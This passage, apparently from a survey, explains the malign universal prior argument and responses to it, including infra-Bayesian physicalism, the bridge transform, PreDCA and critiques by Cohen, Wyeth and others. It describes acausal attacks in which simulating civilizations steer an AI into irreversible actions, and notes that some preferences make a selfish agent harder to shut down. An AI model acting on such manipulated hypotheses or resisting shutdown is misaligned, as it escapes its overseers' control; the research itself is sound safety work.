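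In the second tier, the AI learns its goals from a teacher by inverse reinforcement learning. Attackers would presumably design their hypothesis to agree with the true one for a long time before diverging. The AI could therefore give very little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree about the teacher, and learn what the teacher is trying to achieve while they agree. This would teach it only instrumental goals, such as what the teacher wants in place by next year, and not the teacher's ultimate values. A reply compared this to "KWIK" learning, in which a system declines to answer when it is uncertain, and called it a decent approach for people willing to settle for instrumental goals.

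This kind of caution is practical only if the first tier succeeds. In Kosoy's later procedure for consulting a person, a disadvantage of 20 bits required about a million questions. A disadvantage of 500 bits could require about 2^500, more than anyone could answer.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) proposed a new theory of agents that has no bridge rules. Kosoy wrote it with Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor and had worked with Kosoy on the mathematics. Its example of the danger is again Mu, the alien superintelligence from Kosoy's 2016 comment. Mu now simulates the surroundings of Kappa, an AI on Earth, and arranges for the simulation hypothesis to have a simpler bridge rule than the truth. Kappa therefore becomes overwhelmingly confident in the simulation hypothesis, and Mu can then lead it into an irreversible action.

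The reuse of Mu makes this one of the better documented cases of the malign prior argument influencing later work, but the argument was not the theory's only motive. The theory belongs to an older project of "naturalized induction", which Taylor had hoped for in 2017, and Kosoy and Appel list several other faults of cartesian agents. One appears when a towel is thrown over a camera and every pixel goes black. This event takes few bits to describe in terms of observations but many in terms of physics, so a cartesian hypothesis can add, using few extra bits, that everything works differently from that moment on. The agent would then be very uncertain about what follows, although a towel should not make anyone doubt the laws of physics. Another fault is that a cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory such as evolution for explaining how the agent came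 to exist.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the bridge rule matters even for a machine that sees a lot of data. The universal prior's error bound allows only about 1,000 bits of loss for a bridge rule of 1,000 bits, which should soon be small relative to the data, but practical learning methods can be much slower. For example, an agent that has to guess an n-digit password by trial and error needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with n. They also argue that data quickly eliminate bad predictors but may take a long time to separate the few good ones that remain, and a hostile hypothesis can be a good predictor until it attacks.

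### Beliefs made of many distributions

The theory is built on infra-Bayesianism, a more general framework by the same authors. As Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), researchers who analyze learning algorithms usually assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the algorithm considers, and infra-Bayesianism is for situations where they can't assume this. An AI that reasons about the universe it belongs to is always in such a situation, because it is too small to contain a complete description of that universe.

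An ordinary Bayesian agent describes its uncertainty with one probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a whole set of them when it has no basis for choosing among them, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. It judges each option by the worst expected loss in the set:

Θ(L) = the largest θ(L) for any distribution θ in the set Θ

Here L is the loss and θ(L) is its average under θ. Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The agent loses 10 points if it gets wet and 3 if it carries an umbrella. Without the umbrella its worst expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who put the probability at 0.25 would expect to lose 2.5 points without it and would leave it at home.

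### Physics and the results of computations

A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical states a universe can be in and the outputs of computer programs, without mentioning a camera. The outputs are mathematical facts, but an agent can be uncertain about them because no agent has the computing power to work out what every program prints. The physical world can provide evidence about them, just as someone can learn about arithmetic by looking at a calculator's display.

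Kosoy and Appel write Φ for the set of physical states and Γ for the set of all possible lists that give one output for every program. A hypothesis Θ is a set of joint distributions over Γ × Φ. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe atoms and another quantum fields.

The agent's own source code, G, is among the programs. If h is a history of actions and observations, G(h) is the action the agent takes after h. The agent can locate itself by working out which histories a universe runs G on. It therefore starts out knowing that it is this program, whereas a cartesian agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot.

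All this depends on telling which programs a universe runs, which Kosoy and Appel do with the bridge transform, written Br(Θ). There are already two variables, the list of program outputs y and the physical state x, and the transform adds a third, α, which is a set of output lists that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs a program if every list in α gives the same output for it, but may not if their outputs for it differ.

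A distribution over y, α and x belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. The list y is always a member of α.
2. Take any rule s that turns one list of outputs into another. Replace y with s(y), drop every case where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The second condition expresses the idea that changing the output of a program that isn't running should make no physical difference. Kosoy and Appel admit that this idea didn't lead them to the definition, which they justify mainly by its mathematical properties.

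### One program and a lamp

The simplest case has one program that outputs 0 or 1, and a universe that contains only a lamp. In universe A, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. In universe B, the lamp is on half the time, whatever the output. The agent has no idea what the output is, so each hypothesis includes every possible probability that the output is 1.

To test whether universe A could exist without running the program, suppose that the output is 0, the lamp is off, and α contains both 0 and 1. The second condition lets us change the output to 1 and leave the lamp off. Hypothesis A doesn't allow that combination, so this α fails the test. The only α that passes contains 0 alone, so universe A runs the program. In universe B, the same change produces an output of 1 with a lamp that is on half the time. Hypothesis B allows this, so universe B might not run the program.

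For universes between these extremes, Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability that the universe doesn't run the program is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of physical states. For a lamp, d is the difference between its chances of being on under the two outputs. The table adds a third universe, C, with a lamp that follows the program imperfectly.

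| Universe | Chance the lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance it is on if the output is 1 | Greatest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The lamp in universe C behaves as if it shows the program's output 70% of the time and ignores it the other 30%. When it ignores the output, it is on two-thirds of the time. The probability that the lamp is on is therefore 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if the output is 0, and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the output is 1.

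The last column gives only a maximum probability because the transform can show that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. Universe B might contain a scratch on the lamp that depends on the output but is too small for the hypothesis to describe. Kosoy and Appel wanted closer study of a universe to narrow the agent's uncertainty, which requires leaving open the possibility that it will reveal more computations.

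The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the agent gave the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Changing every 0 to 1 would produce a distribution in which the output is always 1, which the hypothesis doesn't include. Both universes would then fail the test, so the program would count as running in each. In a comment on the post, Kosoy gave this as the reason ordinary Bayesianism doesn't work here. With single distributions, the transform counts more or less every program as always running.

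An agent with many hypotheses has to apply the transform to each one before combining them. Suppose one hypothesis describes a universe where the lamp shows the program's output, and another describes a universe where it shows the opposite. The program runs in both universes. If the agent averaged the two hypotheses first, the lamp would seem to carry no information about the output, and the agent would conclude that the program might not be running.

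### Values without a translation

An agent also needs a loss function, but Kosoy and Appel can't define it on physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of them. Requiring each hypothesis to include a translation from its physics into the terms that matter, such as diamonds or paperclips, would add another bridge rule that attackers could exploit. The attackers could write a picture of a diamond-filled world into the simplest part of their own universe that they control, so that a very short translation would map it to diamonds.

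In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the loss depends on the results of computations and on which computations the universe runs. A selfish agent, for example, cares about the histories on which the universe runs the agent's code. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and it counts a diamond as real if the universe runs the corresponding part of a simulation of that theory. This addresses the same difficulty as eliciting latent knowledge, where people had to find a diamond in a predictor's unfamiliar model. Kosoy described the solution as asserting that computations are the correct terms in which to describe the world. Somebody still has to write down the theory that defines diamonds, or people.

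To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its code follows that policy and takes the worst expected loss among them. It accepts responsibility for its action after a history only if the universe ran its code at every earlier point in that history. Otherwise it would have to consider copies of itself created with false memories, and it couldn't learn without being able to trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the theory tentative.

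### Which step of the attack this blocks

Mu can still exist and simulate Kappa, but the comparison of hypothesis lengths changes. A physicalist hypothesis does not describe the position of a camera or an output channel, so in the worked count the honest hypothesis falls from 350 bits to 200. The hostile hypothesis still needs 200 bits for its own physics, plus as many as 70 for the odds that its inhabitants choose to simulate this AI. On these invented figures, the hostile hypothesis no longer has any advantage, and the cautious procedure that needed a million questions might now need a few hundred.

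*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* says that acausal attacks remain possible but that the hostile hypotheses are "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis", which should allow a defence that relies on agreement among hypotheses. These are the same two tiers as in 2017, except that the first is now based on a mathematical theory.

The theory should also weaken Taylor's counterexample, in which aliens build 999 inductors for every real one. The bridge transform depends on whether a universe runs a program on some history, not how many times, so extra copies don't make the aliens' message more probable. The copies could still matter in other ways, because the agent's loss depends on what happens to them.

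But removing bridge rules doesn't affect how many bits each hypothesis needs to describe its physics. Attackers could live in the simplest universe that supports intelligent life, while the honest hypothesis has to describe ours. If our physics took 300 bits instead of 200, the hostile hypothesis would be at least 30 bits shorter. Kosoy's own defence of metacosmology makes this worry more pressing. When a reader of her review found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of that kind, she asked the reader to imagine that only the simulation hypothesis explained the exact values of certain physical constants. The simulation hypothesis would then save bits in describing physics itself, and a physicalist agent would have to count those too.

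Kosoy and Appel prove that, for universes with finitely many states, the bridge transform always exists and ignoring α afterwards gives back the original hypothesis. They also prove that a more detailed hypothesis never leads to a less informative answer about which programs are running. If an environment really does interact with an agent only through actions and observations, and the agent can't run simulations of itself, their theory agrees with the cartesian one on the loss of every policy, as it should.

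"Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a formal theory of naturalized induction" doesn't prove that a physicalist agent would learn anything. Such a proof would normally be a regret bound, which limits how much worse the agent does than if it had known the truth from the start, and the paper leaves this to future work. It also offers no natural candidate for the prior over physicalist hypotheses. The claim that hostile hypotheses would not be overwhelmingly likely is about such a prior, so it remains an informal argument rather than a theorem.

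### Could a cartesian agent work this out for itself?

One reader of the review asked why anyone needs to build physicalism into an AI. The reader reasoned that if Kosoy could invent a theory that resists acausal attacks, a superintelligent AI could presumably invent it too, or read her post.

Kosoy thought a cartesian agent might learn to reason this way by finding a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent, though she said her thoughts hadn't settled. That inner agent's goal would be something like making itself as probable as possible. It might protect the outer agent from Mu, but it could also be a worse danger, since it would have goals of its own. Christiano had described the same danger in 2020, when he argued that a better prior can appear inside a worse one in the form of an agent. Both concluded that designers should supply the better way of reasoning at the start, although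 Christiano looked for it in people's judgments and Kosoy in mathematics.

The same reader preferred a simpler defence, in which the AI is averse to revising its whole picture of the world on the basis of anthropic arguments and stops to ask whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stops at every small conflict will stop constantly, and that if designers allow some margin, the hostile hypotheses will exceed it, because from a cartesian point of view they are astronomically more likely than the truth.

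They also disagreed about how much control programmers would have over the hypotheses an AI considers. The reader pointed out that human genes don't seem to favor one kind of bridge rule over another. Whatever people have that resembles a bridge rule emerges from a complicated learning process, and an AI's ways of thinking might emerge similarly. Kosoy replied that programmers do have this control, because they write specific code that works well for some hypotheses and not for others. This is true of the kind of system she hopes to design, but it helps much less with a large neural network, because its programmers choose a training procedure and don't know what hypotheses the result contains.

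### Asking who could have prevented the AI

In 2022 Kosoy turned the theory into an alignment proposal called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). It handles attackers by looking for them inside each hypothesis.

An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have prevented the AI's code from running. The engineers who built the AI are precursors because they could have decided not to build it. If the AI is in Mu's simulation, Mu is a precursor too, because Mu could have left the simulation switched off. For each hypothesis, the AI would find all of its own precursors and check whether any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If so, the hypothesis probably describes a hostile simulation, and the AI would discard it. In the remaining hypotheses, the AI would work out which precursors are human, infer what they want and act on some combination of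 their goals.

Finding precursors requires a test for whether a program is an agent. Kosoy and Appel had defined the intelligence of a program G, relative to a loss function, as

g = −log Pr(a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as G)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, G scores 10 bits. Bengio's measure of agency works in much the same way. The AI would look for goals at which a program scores highly, and would prefer simple ones. A reader of an explanation of the proposal suggested that this might fail when applied to people. Given enough observed actions, the goal that best explained someone's behaviour might be "do exactly what this brain would do", and the AI would learn nothing from that about what the person wants.

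The first weakness Kosoy lists is in the definition of a precursor. The theory can determine what would have happened if H had acted differently only when the hypothesis leaves H's action open. If the hypothesis already implies that H creates the AI, the question has no consistent answer, and the AI may fail to recognize H as a precursor. She suggested also considering the question under a vaguer version of the hypothesis. Another weakness is that she had no concrete plan for a classifier that could tell humans from hostile aliens, and building one would require knowledge from outside computer science. Finally, once the AI was confident that it had identified the right people, it would stop deferring to them except where their inferred goals called for it.

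The classifier might be unnecessary. Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents who share a universe, can observe each other closely and start from compatible priors will reach compatible beliefs. A cartesian AI and its user don't tend to do this, because the simulation hypothesis looks far more convincing to the AI than to the user, whom no attacker has a reason to target. For physicalists, a simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to include the user in detail. The user should then find the simulation hypothesis just as plausible, and the AI would still be acting for the user. Kosoy hadn't proved this. She noted that attackers might get by with a rough simulation of the user, and that the theorem might require the AI and the user to have similar goals already, which would make it circular.

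Another commenter asked whether every dangerous agent would be inside a hypothesis. An AI needs some method for finding and updating its hypotheses, and a sophisticated method might itself contain an agent, which could favor hypotheses that subtly misrepresent the user. Kosoy answered that she intended to use only methods with a mathematical guarantee, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that they converge on the right hypothesis. The commenter accepted this answer. This requirement means that PreDCA can't be added to an existing AI system and that its safety depends on theorems that don't yet exist.

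### Worlds worse than nothing

Kosoy considers the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to her theory. Under this principle, running more computations can never increase the agent's loss. It follows from the agent's worst-case reasoning, because the bridge transform never rules out that a universe runs some further program.

She illustrated it with an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. Write L(R) for its loss if the universe runs only the red experience, L(G) for only the green, L(RG) for both and L(∅) for neither. The principle requires that

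L(∅) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(RG) and L(∅) ≥ L(G) ≥ L(RG)

The agent may prefer either color to the other, but it must like having both at least as much as having just one, and nothing can be worse than having neither. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. For an agent with wider concerns, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse.

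People don't seem to have such preferences. One commenter pointed out that it is easy to imagine outcomes worse than death. This matters for an AI that is supposed to learn what people want, and Kosoy and Appel note that such preferences also make it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

They offered several possible responses and were unsure which was right. Perhaps only perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, and humans, who took centuries to stop regarding their own minds as special, are not perfect physicalists. The theory might also be wrong, but the obvious fix would remove the property that more detailed hypotheses give more informative answers, and they expected losing it to interfere with learning. A preference for death over some other outcome might instead reflect beliefs about what comes afterwards, since an agent can never be certain that death is the end. Finally,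 they suggested accepting the principle and its odd consequences.

They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that had learned a person's goals in this distorted form would choose wrongly if its only options were destroying everything and something even worse, but much would already have to have gone wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. They added that a more careful analysis could reveal other failures.

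About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of still meant accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presented new definitions meant to remove the requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version. If they work, the objection no longer counts against the theory as a whole, though results proved with the old definitions may not hold under the new ones.

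### From theory to a working system

No computer could run the theory as Kosoy and Appel first stated it. Evaluating a policy requires applying the bridge transform to every hypothesis in the prior, and they had not worked out how much computation the transform takes. PreDCA adds a search through all the programs in each hypothetical universe for those that behave like agents. People who have tried to explain PreDCA assume that a real AI would make increasingly good guesses about these quantities instead of calculating them. An approximation might allow the attack that the exact theory is meant to prevent, since an attacker could look for cases in which the guesses are wrong.

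The mathematics has also limited how many people can check the work. One reader of the original post wanted to understand it but reported being "immediately hit with a giant wall of math". Another asked for an explanation, with essentially no mathematics, of why the theory matters. Kosoy said at the time that Appel was working on a textbook.

Her proposal has since changed its name. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 survey of the wider research programme, calls it physicalist superimitation and describes it as a hypothesized protocol designed to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. More recent discussion has been about "computational superimitation" (COSI), which appears to be the next version.

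Much of the progress has been in the general theory of learning. In the year after the original post, Kosoy mostly worked on regret bounds for a simple class of infra-Bayesian decision problems. She made little progress on the open questions about physicalism but found no new faults in it. Her later work includes a paper with Appel as first author on regret bounds for robust decision-making, in which each model assigns a set of probability distributions to each decision. Another paper covers learners that may give several answers at once when they are unsure. These papers give the kind of guarantee that the physicalist theory lacks, but for agents that choose and observe in the ordinary way.

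A critic worried that Kosoy and Appel might decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence based on COSI, whose assumptions very few people understand well enough to question. Kosoy, replying for herself and her research group, CORAL, said she does hope to build one, but only after the theory is much more developed and the group has tested its assumptions mathematically and in small working models. The group would also have to believe that another project was about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She said the group would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without one, it would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

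## Does the original argument hold up?

Kosoy's theory and learning the prior would both be less urgent if the attack that Christiano described in 2016 couldn't happen. Critics have challenged almost every step of his argument. Nobody has proved or refuted it, and many of the disputes depend on program lengths that no one has measured.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Vlad Mikulik wrote in 2018 that Christiano's post had confused him for a long time, largely because of its framing. He reduced the argument to one premise. For some strings, a program containing a reasoner that decides to predict the string can be described in fewer bits than the string's "intended generator", the source a person would naturally think of. For a camera's data, the intended generator is the honest hypothesis. If the premise holds for a string, most of that string's probability comes from reasoners.

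It is easy to believe that a simulated civilization could account for most of the probability of some strange strings. Suppose a camera's data break off and are followed by 10,000 bits of computer code that would give such a civilization power over us. Nothing in our universe would naturally make a camera record this code, so the honest hypothesis, which takes 350 bits in the worked count, would also have to spell out the code, for a total of about 10,350 bits. A program containing a civilization that wants to send the code might take only 400 bits (an invented figure), and nearly all of the string's probability would then come from that program. But the ordinary continuation of the camera's data, at 350 bits, would still be 2^50 times as likely as the code, so nobody would be misled.

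Mikulik found it very plausible that some strings are affected in this way. Christiano made the stronger claim that when people make important decisions, the corrupted continuation would often be at least as likely as the honest one. Mikulik thought the two continuations could be roughly as likely as each other for something like camera data, since each program has to describe a universe and a place to read from, but he doubted that simulated agents quite dominate the prior. He also pointed out that some reasoners might want the true continuation to be more likely, in which case the prediction would be right because of their influence.

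### Guessing how the output is read

Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI and the cautious imitator, argued in 2021 that hostile programs don't make up most of the universal prior. Christiano replied with a story told from inside one of the prior's hypotheses.

In the story, our descendants spread through the universe and discover that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. They have simulated huge numbers of civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define its universal prior. Turing machines don't seem natural or profound to them, so finding one underneath their physics suggests that they may exist inside somebody's inductor. They decide to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on influencing its users. Even if they did this with only 1% probability, the hypothesis would lose just 7 bits.

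They then have to guess which features of their universe the program prints. They might run experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or build vast numbers of cameras, but they never find out whether any of it works.

Cohen thought an impossibility result undermined the story, because the universe's inhabitants cannot see the rule for printing bits. He imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which is the real one. However intelligent they are, they can pick the right rule only with probability 3^(−80), a penalty of about 127 bits.

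Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would behave as Christiano's bit count requires. A sensible agent choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't flip a coin and then act as if the gamble were certain to return 1. But Christiano's inhabitants guess the output rule and act on that guess, and only the coin flips add to the hypothesis's length in bits. Cohen thought that if a lucky guess replaces reasonable behavior at every step, the inhabitants' goals explain very little. It might then take fewer bits to write the anthropic update into a program directly.

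Christiano answered that the honest program needs an output rule too, and that none of Cohen's 3^80 rules would read a camera, because doing so takes a lot of extra machinery. He therefore considered all the ways of adding an output to a given physics, and supposed that one in 2^1000 reads a particular camera while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe. An advanced civilization could control those events. It wouldn't have to identify the true rule, because the rules that read those events would already have 2^400 times the weight of the rules that read the camera, enough to make up for a great many coin flips.

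Christiano illustrated this with the Game of Life. A camera's data might end up as magnetized patches on a moving hard drive, and a program would have to describe all of that in terms of cells before it could read one bit. A civilization could instead write its data into a single cell, one step after another. Christiano acknowledged that an early camera has some advantages, such as existing when the world contains fewer interesting structures that a program might read by mistake, but he thought these effects were small.

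Cohen is right that a civilization, however intelligent, can't work out an output rule that leaves no evidence. But this defeats the malign prior argument only if output rules are spread so evenly that no place a civilization can control is easier to read than a camera. Christiano gave good reasons to expect otherwise, though he made up both exponents in his estimate.

The program also has to specify when to start reading. A participant in the discussion of Mikulik's post worried that if life needs a very long time to evolve and study the prior, the starting time alone could take a huge number of bits. The same participant suggested that the program could instead wait for a short trigger pattern at a particular place, which the civilization would produce when it was ready. If the readings there were random, a 60-bit pattern would appear by accident about once in 10^18 readings, so 60 bits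 could be enough for a very long wait. The honest program needs a starting time too, which reduces the difference between the two programs.

### Is importance easy to define?

Another commenter on Mikulik's post questioned the anthropic update. The commenter argued that if predicting a string is useful to many people, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should provide a short program for the string with no agents in it. The simulated civilization would then be unnecessary.

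Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. If one string in a quadrillion is important, a program that considers only important strings saves about 50 bits. The writer still thought it unlikely that defining importance directly would take fewer bits than describing a universe where life evolves, but accepted that it might, writing that "I agree that the entire game is in the constants".

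One of the argument's weakest points is its dependence on constants, the fixed numbers of bits that theorists usually ignore because they stop mattering as data accumulate. Here, the constants determine which hypothesis gets the most weight.

### Predicting a more powerful predictor

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, including any computer in a simulated universe. In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist asked how the inhabitants of a simulated universe could then search for people who use Solomonoff induction. If those people can calculate the universal prior exactly, no ordinary program can simulate their universe. If they use an approximation, the inhabitants can simulate them, but the malign prior argument then works only if the inhabitants' behavior influences the approximation, and an argument about the exact prior doesn't show that it would.

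A practical approximation of the prior would probably favor fast programs, because its users don't want to wait for long simulations. A program that simulates a whole civilization would get very little weight, so its inhabitants couldn't influence the approximation even though they could reason about it. They can influence the exact prior, but they can't calculate how to use that influence.

Simulating the target also creates a timing problem. The target's universe contains a predictor that runs many programs, one of which contains the inhabitants. Each copy of their universe runs more slowly than the one outside it, because the simulation also has to calculate many other things. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, they sent that output long ago and can no longer change it.

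One commenter replied that the inhabitants don't have to simulate the predictor, only to find a more efficient algorithm than the one it uses, and almost every problem can be solved by algorithms that differ widely in efficiency. Similarly, an expert on a panel of ten can guess which signs of competence a government will look for and try to make a good impression, without building copies of the government and the other nine experts. The commenter agreed that a predictor would be safe from this if it made the best possible use of its computing power, but the predictors people build usually don't.

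The two also disagreed about whether the exact prior is a good guide to approximations. nostalgebraist compared the problem to air flowing around a wing. Air has very low viscosity, but a calculation that sets the viscosity to zero misses the thin layer next to the surface and gets the large-scale result badly wrong. Ignoring approximation might cause a similar error when an approximate predictor contains other approximate predictors, since each level could be cruder than the last. The commenter agreed that the argument would fail if approximation mattered this much, but thought it probably didn't, and gave the example of a chess program that plays well even though it treats the moves deep in its search as random.

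A third participant thought that self-reference might turn any message into noise. If the inhabitants see a forecast of their own output and then act on it, the forecast must remain true after they have seen it. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such forecast is that each player chooses at random. The reply was that other situations are less restrictive. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, the forecast has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Both sides thought a formal model would help, but neither had one.

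The objection works against the literal story, in which a civilization searches for exact copies of Solomonoff induction. It has less force against Taylor's example of the person in the sealed room. The data there come from a sensor, and before the first important forecast they need not depend on the predictor's output, so the civilization could compute these data by simulating the room and its surroundings. If people follow the predictor's advice for years, the later data do depend on its output, and the civilization then has to solve the problem that nostalgebraist described.

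Limiting the predictor's computing power doesn't clearly make it safe either. Commenters on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about the version with fixed limits on program length and running time. One argued that simulating our universe takes so much computation that such a limit would usually exclude the honest hypothesis. On this view, the predictor would work only because a brute-force search had found an efficient program, which could be an agent with its own goals. The other answered that scientists also use approximations that need less computation, and that the bound on the predictor's errors still holds. The first commenter considered paying $400 for a post explaining how an error bound could exclude agents that choose when to make mistakes.

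### Would anyone attack, and would the attacks cancel out?

nostalgebraist also asked why a civilization would do any of this. If everyone lives in some computable universe and is trying to work out which, a civilization that corrupts the prior is making life harder for reasoners like itself. Civilizations that think alike could all see this and leave the prior alone. Another participant agreed that this might be the stable outcome, but suggested that some civilizations might build powerful AI systems too naive to consider that anyone could be manipulating them. Those systems would still be worth attacking.

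Mikulik had a similar doubt. He thought reasoners who believe that nobody acts on the exact prior would have little reason to spend resources on it, though a few might do so by mistake.

These doubts about motive are reasonable, but the restraint that nostalgebraist describes would have to be almost universal to change the bit count much. Even if only one civilization in a billion attacks, the malign hypothesis loses just 30 bits.

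Even if many civilizations attacked, they might want different things. One of Wyeth's commenters argued that you can't infer what a simulation's creators want from learning that you are in one, because every kind of creator exists somewhere. Wyeth had listed coordination among the attackers as an obstacle, but he thought their values might have enough in common to push predictions in one direction anyway. Christiano expected the civilizations to reach bargains early in their histories to avoid wasting resources. Wyeth thought this could be difficult, since civilizations in computable universes can't calculate the universal prior and may struggle to reason about one another.

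### What if the predictor is right?

The objections so far assume that a predictor influenced by simulated civilizations has been fooled. Wyeth used to think that this influence was reasonable and not an attack. On that view, if the universal prior gave significant weight to the possibility that the predictor was in a simulation whose creators might interfere, then people should take that possibility seriously too.

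After rereading Christiano's post and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing". He imagines a superintelligent Oracle that always tries to give its best honest prediction. Humanity is close to war with an alien civilization and asks the Oracle which choice its President is more likely to approve of in ten years, fighting or giving in. By normal calculations, humans would win and the President would be glad they had fought. But the Oracle also knows Nick Bostrom's argument that a mind like its own may be in a simulation. If it concludes that it probably is in one, its answer will depend on what the simulation's creators would do next.

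This example doesn't depend on counting bits or choosing a reference machine. Kosoy had made a similar point in 2016 with the example of Mu. If Matolcsi is right, a sufficiently thoughtful predictor is vulnerable even if several of the technical objections above hold. But the Oracle has to be persuaded that it is in a simulation and have some idea of what the simulation's creators want. The universal prior gives an exact rule for weighing such hypotheses, while Matolcsi's version depends on whether the Oracle finds a philosophical argument convincing.

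Wei Dai had given Wyeth a count that makes the simulation hypothesis look respectable. Suppose that our universe and the simulators' universe have the same physics but different starting conditions, and write K for the length of the shortest description. The two hypotheses then have these lengths:

Real planet: K(physics) + K(our starting conditions) + K(our planet's location)

Simulated planet: K(physics) + K(their starting conditions) + K(the simulation's location)

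The totals should be about the same, because the simulators and their technology arise from the starting conditions and don't have to be described separately. If the simulators run a trillion copies of our planet, each with about the same weight as the real one, the copies together outweigh it by about a trillion to one. Dai also had to assume that civilizations like ours are fairly likely to go on to run such simulations.

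Wyeth pointed out that the simulation hypothesis must also specify when the simulators will intervene. They would choose moments that are easy to describe, which are rare. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so in a history of 2^40 steps they make up less than one step in a million. People who saw one such moment after another pass without interference should eventually conclude that they aren't in this kind of simulation. But that could take many years, and Dai had suggested that simulators could keep restarting their copies from the latest untouched state of our world, so that the total weight of the simulations never fell.

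### A predictor surprised to be a computer

Wyeth partly changed his mind at a conference on agent foundations, after talking with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. He already knew that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, but he now saw why this could matter to the argument.

We know that anything reasoning about our universe must be part of it, but a Solomonoff inductor doesn't have this information. A non-malign hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensor and not from the inside of a star. The simulators' hypothesis needs few of these bits, because the anthropic update supplies most of the information. So part of its advantage comes from the inductor treating something as improbable that it should expect. Kosoy gives a very similar diagnosis, attributing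 the problem to the cartesian point of view.

Wyeth compares the resulting error to an argument for God. A person who believes that minds are separate from matter might find it remarkable that they are a conscious being and not a rock, and conclude that a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in them. Wyeth used to think Solomonoff induction would rule out such reasoning as too complicated, but he now thinks it would give it too much weight.

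Wyeth doubts that the malign hypothesis could gain much from simulators living in a very simple universe. If such a universe produces intelligent life, its physics also provides a short definition of intelligence. An honest hypothesis could use that definition to find the places in our universe where intelligent beings make predictions. Its description of our sensor therefore can't be much longer than the description of the simulators' physics. If Wyeth is right, Kosoy's procedure of asking people when the hypotheses disagree might be practical even for an ordinary inductor.

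He also lists conditions the argument depends on. The simulators' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there, because a program with a ready-made definition of intelligence could use it to find our sensor directly. The simulators probably have to appear fairly early, since very late times may be hard to specify. They have to care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they need enough computing power to run many simulations. Our own universe has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators would need far more simulations to include it. He concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

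### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) presents a theory of agents that do model themselves as part of the world. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own decisions as coming from outside the world. The new agents also predict their own actions, and each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment.

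An agent that considers every computable universe can't itself be computed, so the universe it lives in isn't among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by giving the programs that serve as hypotheses access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. The agent can then include its own universe among its hypotheses, and its predictions converge on the truth.

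The theory also gives these agents a reason to expect that parts of their environment resemble them. If π is the agent's way of choosing actions, ν is its environment and λ is the universe that combines them, their similarity is approximately

K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ)

up to a constant. For example, an agent that takes 500 bits to describe and an environment that takes 600 might need only 650 together if the environment contains other agents built in the same way. The similarity is then 450 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links beliefs about the agent and its environment like this, whichever reference machine defines it.

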